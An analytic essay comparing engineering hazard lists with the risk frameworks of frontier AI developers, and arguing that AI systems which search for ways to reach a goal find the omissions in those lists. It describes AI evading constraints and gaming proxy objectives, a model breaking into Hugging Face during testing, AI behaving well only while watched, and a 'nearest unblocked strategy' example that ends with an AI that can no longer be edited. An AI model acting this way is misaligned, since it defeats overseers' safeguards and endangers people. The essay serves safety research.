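# Why Hazard Lists May Fail Differently for AI Systems That Search for Ways Around Constraints

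## Hazard lists and how they fail for passive technologies

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, manage risk partly by listing the ways a system could do serious harm, testing for each, and putting safeguards in place. Chemical companies and aircraft makers have worked this way for decades, and their lists have occasionally left out the hazard that later caused a disaster. Hazard lists may fail differently for AI because, unlike a reactor vessel, an AI system may try many ways of reaching a goal and keep those that work.

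Suppose a vessel in a chemical plant holds a reaction that gives off heat, and water running through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm, such as loss of cooling or a corroded vessel wall. The hazard list is the set of hazards that the plant's safety process names and then tests for or guards against. A risk category is a broad heading, such as "toxic release", that covers many routes to harm. A route is one sequence of events that leads to harm. For instance, a fitter shuts the cooling valve for a repair, nobody tells the next shift, the operators start the feed, the temperature rises, and the relief valve that should let the pressure out is blocked.

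Completeness is the degree to which a list contains every hazard that matters, at a stated level of detail. A list that reads "fire, explosion, toxic release" is close to complete for a chemical plant, since nearly every serious accident falls under one of its headings, but it is almost useless for deciding where to put a valve. A list of the routes to those accidents would be very useful, but nobody will ever finish one. Two people can disagree about whether a list is complete because one is thinking of categories and the other of routes.

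### How engineers draw up the list

*Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) describes hazard identification as the weakest link in risk assessment. It reports that engineers have identified hazards systematically since the late 1960s, using the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). According to *Hazard identification* (2022), a guidance note from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, NOPSEMA, the process aims to ensure that the operator and the workforce know of existing hazards that could lead to a major accident, and recognise new ones before they are introduced. The rest of the safety process depends on this step, because an operator cannot deliberately guard against a hazard that nobody has identified.

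A HAZOP is a long meeting with a fixed agenda. The team first divides the plant into nodes. According to the process-safety consultancy Primatech, these are generally pipe sections and vessels that hold, or may hold, process chemicals, though a node can also be a control loop or a step in a procedure. For each node the team writes down what the designers intended, which for the cooling line might be a certain flow of water at a certain temperature. The team then takes each parameter of that intention, such as flow, temperature or pressure, and puts a guideword in front of it: no, more, less, reverse or other than.

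"No flow" is a deviation, and the team asks what could cause it, such as a failed pump, a closed valve or a plugged strainer. The team then traces the consequences. The vessel warms, the reaction speeds up, the pressure rises, and the vessel may burst. The team notes the existing safeguards, perhaps a temperature alarm and a relief valve, and recommends more if those look too weak. Then it moves on to "less flow" and the other deviations, continuing through the last node. The guidewords help because people tend to think of accidents they have seen before. Even if nobody in the room has known water to run backwards through that line, the team has to discuss "reverse flow" because it is on the agenda.

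FMEA begins with parts instead of process conditions. The analyst divides the plant into components and lists the ways each can fail. The cooling valve can stick open, stick shut, leak or respond late. For each failure mode, the analyst records the cause, the effect on nearby equipment and on the whole plant, and the control that should detect it. Many companies also score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the scores, for a maximum of 1,000, to decide which failure modes to address first.

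Either technique produces a long list, but the list covers combinations of problems poorly. A plant with 100 nodes, five parameters and seven guidewords has 3,500 possible deviations, some of them meaningless. A patient team can review these in a matter of weeks, but no team can review the roughly 6.1 million pairs, so analysts mostly consider deviations one at a time. They can therefore miss an accident that requires two minor deviations at once. They can also miss one in which every component works as intended but the interaction between components causes the accident. Systems-theoretic hazard analysis, a newer technique, aims to find accidents of this second kind.

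Judgment also limits the list. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* points out that every method of this kind depends on a team's brainstorming and on its subjective view of which events are possible and credible. A team can therefore miss a route by never thinking of it, or by thinking of it and rejecting it as impossible or not credible.

### How much the lists miss

The share of accident scenarios that a competent HAZOP misses is hard to measure because nobody has the full set of scenarios to compare it against. An investigator can check whether the earlier study listed accidents that later happened, but this covers only the scenarios that have already occurred. Another approach is to have two teams study the same plant separately. If one team finds 80 scenarios, the other finds 70, and 56 appear on both lists, a standard estimate that biologists use to count wildlife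 puts the total at 80 × 70 / 56 = 100. The teams have found 94 of these between them. The estimate assumes that a scenario one team overlooks is no harder than average for the other to find. Two teams with the same training and the same handbook will break that assumption because they tend to miss the same scenarios, so the true total is higher than the estimate.

Specialists mostly discuss completeness in qualitative terms. Cameron and colleagues state that HAZOP and FMEA "do not guarantee completeness" and that attempts to automate part of the HAZOP process have not been fully satisfactory, but they give no miss rate. A miss rate may also be hard to define, since companies do not all run the same procedure. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies, chosen to reflect the range of companies and installations, by interview, questionnaire and correspondence.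 They found that practice diverged substantially from the classical HAZOP even on conventional process systems. Primatech describes one such departure, in which some companies merge lines and large vessels into "super nodes" to save time and may miss scenarios as a result.

Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led many thousands of HAZOPs, claims that 70 to 80 per cent of major accidents occur during non-routine operation, such as start-up, shutdown and maintenance. It adds that when its own studies have missed a scenario, the usual reason is that the client did not agree to analyse those modes. The firm is assessing its own work and attributing the misses to its clients, and its figure is a share of accidents by operating mode, not a share of scenarios missed. The general direction of the claim is still believable. If it is right, a team can carefully examine every pipe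 in steady operation and leave out most of the risk. This evidence does not show how large the gap is in an ordinary plant's list, but there seems to be little doubt that a gap exists.

### The Comet and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge

In 1952 the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to enter service. In January and April 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing everyone aboard. Investigators at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment put the fuselage of another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. After a combined total of about 3,000 real and simulated flights, the cabin burst from a crack that began near the corner of an opening in the skin.

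Engineers at the time were familiar with metal fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated load, and de Havilland had tested for it. A trial section of the cabin had survived more than 15,000 pressure cycles. But the engineers had earlier loaded that section to about twice its working pressure to prove its static strength. The overload stretched the metal slightly at the points of highest stress and left it in compression there, which slows the growth of cracks. The trial section was therefore more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft that carried passengers. De Havilland had fatigue on its list of hazards, but missed early cracking at the corner of a cut-out under cabin pressure because a test result seemed to rule it out.

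The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of roughly 40 miles an hour. Its designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push, and the bridge could have withstood a much harder push than it got that day. They had not considered that a light, narrow and flexible deck can start to twist in a steady wind, and that the twisting can then draw more energy from the air with each swing. Wind had wrecked suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but by the 1930s most bridge engineers no longer considered those collapses relevant to their work, and their calculations dealt with static loads.

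Both omissions fell under headings that were already on the list. The engineers missed them because they misunderstood the processes those headings covered.

### An unlisted failure is no likelier for being unlisted

The aircraft and the bridge were passive technologies: their behaviour did not depend on finding ways to reach a goal. This has a consequence for lists which is easy to overlook because it seems so obvious. Let *p*ᵢ be the yearly probability of an accident by route *i*, and *c*ᵢ the harm that the accident would do. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the safeguards stop every route on the list *L*. The risk that remains is

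R(L) = Σ *p*ᵢ*c*ᵢ, summed over all routes *i* that are not in *L*.

For a bridge, each *p*ᵢ depends on steel, weather, traffic and workmanship, but not on *L*. When the engineers add a route to the list, the remaining risk falls by that route's share and the other terms do not change. An unlisted failure is no more likely than it would have been if nobody had written a list.

A partial list therefore reduces risk roughly in proportion to how much it covers. Imagine a plant with 1,000 equally harmful routes to disaster, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. With no safeguards, the plant can expect a disaster about once in 100 years. If engineers list and block 950 of the routes, that becomes once in 2,000 years, so a list that is 95 per cent complete removes 95 per cent of the risk. Engineers also tend to discover the frequent routes early, often through near misses, so the routes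 still missing from the list are mostly rare. After the Comet inquiry, manufacturers began fatigue-testing whole airframes, and this did not make other kinds of structural failure more frequent.

The independence is not perfect. A relief valve that saves a vessel from bursting can release toxic gas, and a stiffer beam takes up load that used to go elsewhere. Engineers can usually calculate such side effects. A more interesting exception arises when the designers of a passive technology actively search for a design that satisfies the list. An earlier plan for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had stiffening trusses 25 feet deep. Leon Moisseiff, the consulting engineer behind the final design, replaced them with girders 8 feet deep, which cost less, looked more graceful and passed the checks then in use. Moisseiff was in effect searching for the cheapest bridge that would satisfy a list of loads, and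 the search led him towards a design whose weakness the list did not cover.

### How AI developers identify risks now

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, follows international standards in defining risk identification as finding, recognising and describing risks. In AI, the published results of risk identification are mostly risk categories. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four systemic risks that signatories must assess and asks them to look for others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) uses the same four because OpenAI wrote it to meet the Code and a California law. OpenAI also keeps a framework of its own design, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The counterparts at the other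 two large Western developers are Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose version 3.1 was the latest that Google DeepMind had listed by July 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4.

| Document | Risk categories |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
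| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The same four |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key domains |

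The lists overlap a good deal, but their differences suggest judgment more than a shared method. Anthropic, for example, has no separate threshold for either cyberattack or manipulation.

OpenAI is the most explicit about how a category gets onto its list. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. There must be an identifiable causal pathway to the harm, and evaluations must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something nobody could bring about with the tools of 2021 or so, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These are sensible rules for deciding where to spend effort, but they exclude from the tracked categories any danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, however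 large it is. Such a danger can become a "research category", for which OpenAI promises further study and, in some cases, extra safeguards. There were five research categories in 2025. Four concern what a model might do of its own accord: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, autonomous replication, and undermining safeguards. The fifth is nuclear and radiological threats.

Google analyses "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. A model that reaches none of the resulting capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, because it should lack the capabilities that severe harm requires. This inference depends on how complete the list of paths is. Google appears to recognise this, since it commits to keep assessing whether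 there are other domains of severe risk. Outside raters have also begun to score developers on how they search for unknown risks.

Anthropic requires itself to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must give the criteria the company used to decide which threats to assess. The misalignment case in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, the seventh of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". That is close to a claim of completeness, and Anthropic deserves credit for stating it as a numbered premise that critics can attack. Other developers' frameworks need a similar premise but mostly don't state it.

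In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it needed something broader than its current Preparedness Framework. The immediate reasons were a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. Nobody was monitoring the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," Pachocki said. OpenAI had prioritised monitoring the work it considered most dangerous. This omission is similar to the one involving the Comet's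 trial section, where an earlier assessment had given false reassurance.

The old categories remained in use. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI applied the existing threshold and designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI set out early guidelines for safety cases (structured arguments from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable) and said that a framework to codify them was in preparation.

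Ziosi and colleagues see several weaknesses in how developers identify hazards. Developers concentrate on what models can do and are inclined to do, and look less systematically at what a model has access to and where it runs. In the chemical plant, this would be like listing the properties of every substance but paying less attention to the pipework. The reviewers call this a failure of implementation, which implies that developers could do better with existing methods. For unknown risks and unprecedented events, they think the established methods themselves are inadequate. Databases of past AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, so they tend to reflect what drew public attention, which may not be what was most probable or most severe. Ready-made taxonomies of AI risk reduce blind spots but can give a misleading sense of completeness, a warning the reviewers take from earlier work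 by Koessler and Schuett.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, American aviation standards say that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Anyone who can work to that standard has usable estimates of *p*ᵢ for the listed failures. AI developers mostly set thresholds on capability, as a proxy for the probability and severity of harm, so they seldom have an estimate of *p*ᵢ even for the hazards they list.

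Ziosi and colleagues say that HAZOP and related methods work less well for frontier AI because these systems are complex and general-purpose and have non-linear interactions. These are good reasons, but they would apply equally to a sufficiently complicated machine with no goal.

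## The argument that a searching system finds what the list leaves out

Incomplete hazard lists work reasonably well for bridges and chemical plants because leaving a failure off the list doesn't make it more likely. That may not hold for a system that searches for ways to reach a goal.

Suppose a haulage company puts an AI system in charge of scheduling and tells it to cut the average delivery time. The company forbids schedules that break speed limits, exceed drivers' legal hours or overload a lorry, but forgets to say that lorries must come in for brake inspections. A lorry can't make deliveries while it is being inspected, so schedules that put off inspections tend to have shorter average delivery times. If the system compares enough schedules, it will probably choose one with overdue inspections, although nobody wanted this and no part of the system has malfunctioned.

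The general argument has five premises:

1. The system selects actions by how well they serve an objective.
2. Some harmful actions serve that objective better than the safe ones do.
3. The hazard list blocks only what it names.
4. The space of possible actions is too rich for anyone to name every harmful one.
5. The search is strong enough to reach a harmful action that the list does not name.

If all five are true, the system will tend to choose a harmful action that the list omits. A searching system considers or tries many options and keeps those that score well on some objective. This selection leads it towards omissions in the list, which a passive technology would run into only by chance.

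### Who has made the argument

Most versions of this argument are part of a larger case that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. A reader can accept the narrower claim about lists without accepting the rest, since a failure like the haulage scheduler neglecting its brakes could happen without endangering humanity.

An early version of this argument appears in Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an online encyclopaedia article on the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It advises designers to ask whether an AI could get more of its objective in a clever and unexpected way. Its main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general intelligence that maximises a numerical reward. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the reward and so train it to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed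 out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the reward channel. A gentler example in the article comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who thought that a drive to compress sensory data would lead an AI to do science and make art. Both might improve compression a little, but the AI could do far better by arranging to receive encrypted streams of zeros and then the key.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and raised this to more than 10 per cent a year later. Both estimates concern systems that plan, understand what power is good for, and seek it. The argument about lists requires much less of a system, and applies even to the scheduler,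 which has no use for power and need not know that anyone wrote a list.

The closest match in form is in *Extinction Risks from AI*, by Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024). They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and they break one argument for it into numbered steps. The step about restrictions lists four ways a powerful agent could get past them: acting through people and institutions, building copies or tools, attacking the mechanism that enforces the restriction, and doing something nobody foresaw. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. They also assume arbitrarily powerful optimisation from the start, so they grant premise 5, the strength of the search, without defending it.

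Barnett and Gillen (2024) give the fullest defence of the premises in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*. MIRI published the report, but the views are Barnett and Gillen's own. They consider AI systems that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Nobody knows the steps of such a project in advance, so people can specify it only by its outcome. The obstacles are new and varied, so a system that succeeds must be able to work out ways around them as it meets them. Barnett and Gillen argue that an AI with this ability could probably also overcome obstacles that its designers meant to stay in place.

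Barnett and Gillen call a constraint "shallow" if it is easy to state but does not serve its purpose once a system optimises against it. For instance, a ban on explicit falsehoods leaves room to mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. They do not rule out good constraints, but they think a good constraint has to survive a creative search for loopholes.

### A worked example

Suppose a system has 1,000 possible strategies for a task, 50 of them harmful. The list names 48 of the 50, so it is 96 per cent complete. That leaves 952 permitted strategies, 2 of them harmful. The system draws *n* permitted strategies at random, with replacement, and carries out the best.

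Suppose first that the 2 harmful strategies score higher than all the safe ones. The system then does harm whenever at least one of the two turns up among its draws, which has probability

P = 1 − (950/952)ⁿ.

This is 0.2 per cent for a single draw, 19 per cent for 100 draws and 88 per cent for 1,000. If the developers find and name one more hazard, the last figure falls only to 65 per cent. Other assumptions about the scores give very different results:

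| Strategies tried (*n*) | Harmful ones score highest | The same, with one more hazard named | Harmful ones rank 10th and 11th | Score unrelated to harm | Harmful ones score lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 19% | 10% | 7% | 0.2% | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 88% | 65% | 0.007% | 0.2% | practically zero |

With one draw, the list does about as well as it would for a chemical plant. A system without the list would do harm 5 per cent of the time, and the list removes about 96 per cent of that risk. With 1,000 draws and harmful strategies at the top, a system without the list would do harm almost every time, and the list, with the same two omissions, removes only 12 per cent of the risk.

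The probability of an unlisted failure also now depends on what the list contains. Suppose the 50 harmful strategies score about equally well. With no list and 1,000 draws, the system would nearly always choose one of the 50, and the two that the list later omits would account for about 4 per cent of its choices. With the list in place, they account for 88 per cent, making them about 22 times as likely to be chosen, because the other 48 are no longer available. The list still reduces the total probability of harm from near certainty to 88 per cent.

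When the share *q* of permitted strategies that are harmful is small, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−*qn*). If a system searches ten times as many strategies, developers therefore have to cut *q* to a tenth to keep the risk the same. Engineers would struggle to do this if they find the common hazards first and the rare ones slowly.

All of this depends on the harmful strategies scoring highest. If score is unrelated to harm, each permitted strategy is as likely as any other to come out best, and the chance of harm stays at 0.2 per cent however long the search. That figure is an average over many tasks. In about 1 task in 476 the top strategy would be harmful, and a thorough search would choose it every time that task came up. If the harmful strategies score lowest, the system does harm only when every draw is harmful, which has a chance below one in 200,000 with just two draws.

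When the harmful strategies rank 10th and 11th, nine safe strategies score better. The risk first rises with more search, then nearly vanishes because a long search finds one of those nine. For a very strong search to choose a harmful strategy, that strategy has to score better than every safe one available, but a moderate search can choose one that scores better than only most of them.

Premise 2, that some harmful actions serve the objective better than the safe ones, therefore determines whether more search makes harm more likely, makes no difference, or makes the system safer. The strength of the search only changes how large that effect is.

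Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at MIRI, used a similar calculation in 2018 in *Optimization Amplifies*. A number drawn from a normal distribution has only a few chances in 100,000 of lying more than four standard deviations above the mean, but the largest of a million such numbers almost certainly will. Garrabrant stresses that this is true of any optimisation, including kinds with no adversary. The essay also shows that a small change in the objective can reverse the outcome of a strong search. Among many random numbers between 0 and 1, the one furthest from 0.499 will almost certainly be close to 1, while the one furthest from 0.501 will almost certainly be close to 0. With only ten numbers, the two objectives give much the same spread of answers.

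Real systems start with options that resemble what has worked before, so they may reach an unlisted hazard much sooner than they would by drawing strategies at random, as the formula assumes, or they may never consider it. Nobody can measure *n* directly in a language model. The figures illustrate how the premises interact and are not estimates for any actual system.

### When harm serves the objective

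There are two main reasons to expect premise 2 to be true fairly often. The first is that developers usually give a system a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what people want. Taking care uses time or other resources, and a proxy may count these without counting the benefit. The haulage company's measure, for example, includes the hours a lorry spends in the workshop but not the condition of its brakes. Later work has developed this observation into theorems about objectives that leave something out.

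The other reason is that some harmful actions are useful for almost any objective. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites work by Turner and colleagues showing that optimal behaviour statistically tends to include keeping options open and gaining resources. It gives the example of an AI managing a supply chain, which would generally benefit from more resources and fewer constraints. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong, but found the empirical evidence weak then.

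Neither reason shows that premise 2 is true of a given task. Harm often gets in the way of success, as it would if the scheduler's lorries kept crashing. In some domains, a system has little to gain from harmful actions. For example, a system that searches only for a proof that a sound proof checker will accept gains nothing by misleading anyone. This would be true of an AI that searched only for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Barnett and Gillen include among their examples of large scientific tasks. The danger of a task therefore depends on whether a shortcut that harms something people care about would raise the score, as well as on the task's difficulty.

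Developers have some control over this. The haulage company could count an overdue inspection as a late delivery, and the schedules it dislikes would drop to the bottom of the ranking. But this works only for harms that somebody has thought to count. An objective that penalises 48 harms is also a kind of hazard list, and it can have omissions too.

### The other premises

The claim that the list blocks only what it names is the most open to challenge after premise 2. It is true almost by definition for a filter that rejects particular actions, but less clearly true for a model trained on examples of bad behaviour. A model that has learned not to exceed the limits on drivers' hours may have learned something about road safety in general, and may leave the brakes alone without being told to. In that case, a list of 48 hazards would also block some that it doesn't name.

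Barnett and Gillen doubt that developers can count on this. They imagine an AI whose trainers want it to make money legally and penalise it for stealing. The AI may come to have the goal of making money legally, or it may keep the goal of making money and acquire a separate mechanism that rejects actions resembling theft. Both versions would behave identically in training. They make a related point with a chess program trained to keep its bishops far apart. If the trainers build this preference into the rough judgment that guides the program's search, a deeper search can override the preference when it conflicts with winning. These thought experiments show that a prohibition could fail to generalise, but real experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

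Few people dispute that there are too many possible actions to list in full. Even a HAZOP team cannot review every pair of deviations in a chemical plant, and an agent that can take any of 20 actions at each of 50 steps has about 10⁶⁵ sequences to choose from. But a large number of possibilities does not by itself make omissions likely. Chess has an enormous number of possible games, but its rules define every legal move, and a program confined to the board can do no damage beyond it. Omissions become likely when the environment has possibilities that its designers do not know about. Kovarik and colleagues give a limited example from the boat-racing game Coast Runners, in which an AI scored points by going round in circles.

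The rarer the omissions in a list, the stronger a search must be to find one. Barnett and Gillen infer the strength of an AI's search from its general ability. They argue that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles while pursuing a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. This is reasonable as long as the obstacles are of the same kind. A scheduler that is excellent at routing lorries round closed roads may be very bad at getting past a password. However, it often needs no such skill to do something the list omits, such as postponing an inspection, because nobody has put an obstacle in the way.

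The remaining premise, premise 1, is that the system selects actions by how well they serve an objective. Quintin Pope objects to loose versions of this claim in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that prediction is something a machine-learning system does, not something it wants, much as people see without making it a priority to see well. A system trained to predict human preferences would therefore not look for ways to make those preferences easier to predict. The objection is good against treating a training score as the finished system's goal, but weaker against a system that has an explicit task and can compare ways of doing it. Premise 1 is also a matter of degree, as Barnett and Gillen accept. Even an approximate search for good schedules can find the missing inspections.

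### Which systems are searching

The definition of a searching system gives clear answers for a bridge and a chess program, but some cases are harder. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, under which a system is an optimiser only if it internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching. Abram Demski responded in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use the word "optimiser" for two things. A selection process can try many options and keep the best. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world and has to steer well along it.

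A thermostat is a control process, not a searching system, although it has something like a goal. It measures the temperature and turns the heating on or off without comparing alternatives. If the installer puts the sensor in a sunny spot, the house will be cold, but the thermostat does nothing to make that mistake more likely when the manual fails to mention it. Carlsmith likewise excludes thermostats because they do not plan with a model of the world.

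A population of bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic is a searching system because it produces many variants, although no single bacterium considers anything. If one cell in 100 million carries a mutation that defeats the drug, an infection of a billion cells contains about ten such cells before treatment begins. The drug kills the others and the ten multiply, so the surviving population consists of variants the treatment fails to cover. This case counts against the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that this kind of adversarial relationship is unique to AI. Carlsmith is more careful, and calls pathogens and computer viruses a closer analogy that still lacks the relevant agency and intelligence. Medicine also offers some encouragement. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once partly because a cell that resists all of them is far rarer than a cell that resists one.

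A firm avoiding tax fits the definition of a searching system. Its accountants compare lawful arrangements and recommend the cheapest, and the tax code blocks only the arrangements its provisions cover. If the harm is lost revenue, premise 2 is true by construction, because the treasury loses every pound the firm saves. Carlsmith classes corporations as human agents, since people are central to them, and argues that human abilities and values limit what they do. An AI system might not have the same limits. But governments have long written rules for searching systems, with mixed results.

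It is hard to say whether a language model with a task is searching. Carlsmith thought it unclear whether a system like GPT-3, which predicts text, plans at all, but noted that a system could plan when given a task and otherwise have no continuing goals. In 2024 Barnett and Gillen thought that models such as GPT-4 behaved as if pursuing outcomes on tasks close to their training, but often failed when they met new obstacles. Whether a system searches also depends on what people build around the model. If a developer samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the combination is searching even if the model is not, and *n* is 100. A coding agent that writes a program, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again is also searching, and most of the search is visible in its logs.

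### Search in training and search by the trained model

A language model also comes from a search. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, and keeps the adjustments that improve a score. Barnett and Gillen define a trained AI as one that developers make mainly by searching a space of programs and choosing among them by their behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser, and they call the resulting model a mesa-optimiser if it runs a search of its own.

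The haulage company could run into trouble through selection in training or through the finished scheduler's own search. If it trains the scheduler in a simulator that leaves out brakes, training will favour models that put off inspections. Even if the finished scheduler only applied a fixed rule, it would do so because training had selected for that rule. Alternatively, the simulator might include brakes and the trained scheduler might compare thousands of plans each morning. It might then find that inspections at a newly opened depot do not appear in the company's records. Training could not have taught it to use that depot, because the depot had not yet opened.

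This difference affects what a list can do. A gap in the training objective tends to make the model repeat a behavior, so testers have a reasonable chance of noticing it before release. But a gap that the trained model finds for itself may depend on details of one situation that no test reproduced.

A system may also learn a different objective from the one its developers intended. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and either would earn the same training score. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to reach red things would search competently for the wrong thing. A comment on the Arbital article makes the same distinction more generally. Developers who optimise for X may get X and regret it, or may get a system that optimises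 for Y. The commenter accepts that both are problems but objects to treating them as one. The caution is sensible, because evidence that training exploits flawed scores is not yet evidence that trained models search for loopholes in use.

Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce models that search internally. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that people expect explicit search because they prefer programs with simple descriptions, but that such programs often take a lot of computation to run. Barnett and Gillen also consider computation, but conclude that training on hard tasks favors search, because working out in advance how to overcome every possible obstacle would take far more computation than working out what to do when an obstacle appears. These positions may be compatible if models use stored habits for familiar problems and something closer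 to search for new ones. The dispute matters less for agents that try things and observe the results, since much of their search takes place outside the network.

### Indifference and intent

None of the five premises involves a wish to do harm. Writing for BBVA OpenMind, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell calls spontaneously evil machine consciousness "vanishingly unlikely". *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise says that power can be useful to an AI that does not want it in any human sense. The haulage scheduler could endanger its drivers without any ill will, because its score does not include their safety.

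A system can also get round a rule without aiming to defeat it. Barnett and Gillen imagine an AI that developers want to confine to a laboratory. It instead learns to let no physical substance out of the building, and then affects the world by sending radio signals to computers elsewhere. It may simply take another path when one is blocked, without representing this as exploiting an edge case. A system of this kind would take a safe route if that route scored slightly higher, which is why changing the scores can work well for harms that the designers have recognised.

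Carlsmith's main worry is a more hostile system, one that models the people who might stop it and acts to prevent them. Such a system might behave well during tests because passing them would serve its objective. Even hazards on the list could then go undetected, a problem that the five premises do not describe. A trial month with no overdue inspections is fair evidence about later months if the haulage scheduler is merely indifferent, but it may reveal very little if the scheduler can detect that the company is watching and its objective depends on the result.

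## Why banning one harmful strategy can lead to a similar one

If the haulage company notices that its lorries are missing brake inspections, it will probably add a rule that every lorry must be inspected on time. The scheduler can no longer postpone inspections, but it can still send the lorries to whichever garage finishes soonest. If that garage barely looks at the brakes, the lorries are about as dangerous as before, and the company now has records that make them look safe.

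Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives this pattern its name. A patch is a constraint people add after seeing or foreseeing a particular bad behaviour. The nearest unblocked strategy is the option most similar to the forbidden one among those the patch does not cover.

In the article's notation, *U*ᵢ is the system's objective in round *i*, and *X*ᵢ is the option that scores highest on it. People see that *X*ᵢ is harmful and add a penalty, *P*ᵢ, which is a large negative number for the options it covers and zero for the rest. The new objective is

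*U*ᵢ₊₁ = *U*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ.

At first this works, and the system settles on an acceptable-looking option from those it already has. Then the system becomes more capable, or somebody gives it new tools, and it can consider new options. The option it now ranks highest, *X*ᵢ₊₁, is very similar to *X*ᵢ but lies just outside *P*ᵢ. People add another penalty, and the cycle repeats.

The replacement for a banned strategy can resemble it because the penalty doesn't change what made the original score well. A simple model shows how broad a ban would have to be. Suppose the harmful strategy scores *G* points more than the best safe one, and changing a strategy by one step never changes its score by more than *L* points. Then every strategy fewer than *G*/*L* steps from the harmful one outscores every safe strategy. If the harmful strategy scores 100, the best safe one scores 40 and each step changes the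 score by at most 5, the ban has to cover everything fewer than 12 steps away. Nobody knows how to count steps between two delivery schedules, and small changes in strategy can change real scores much more sharply. But the model suggests that the highest-scoring harmful strategies are the hardest to ban, because more of the strategies near them also score well.

### An AI told to make people happy

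The article's main example is an AI whose objective is human happiness, measured by the state of people's brains. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. This encourages the programmers to give it more computing power, and the following sequence begins.

| The AI plans to | The programmers then penalise |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
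| Give people cocaine | The AI giving people any drug on a list |
| Develop a new drug that is not on the list | The AI forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine to give people heroin | Any machine forcibly giving people heroin |
| Pay people to give others heroin | Anyone giving people such drugs against their will |
| Advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily | AIs persuading people to use drugs |
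| Alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates | Nothing, because they can no longer edit the AI |

Before the last row there is a calm period in which the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish and all seems well.

The programmers in this story are reasonably intelligent. By the third patch they have moved from named drugs to a general category, and they later have to adjust a patch so that it does not shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. They struggle because they and the AI measure similarity differently. An advertising campaign seems very unlike an injection to a person, but the two are nearly interchangeable if only the resulting brain states count.

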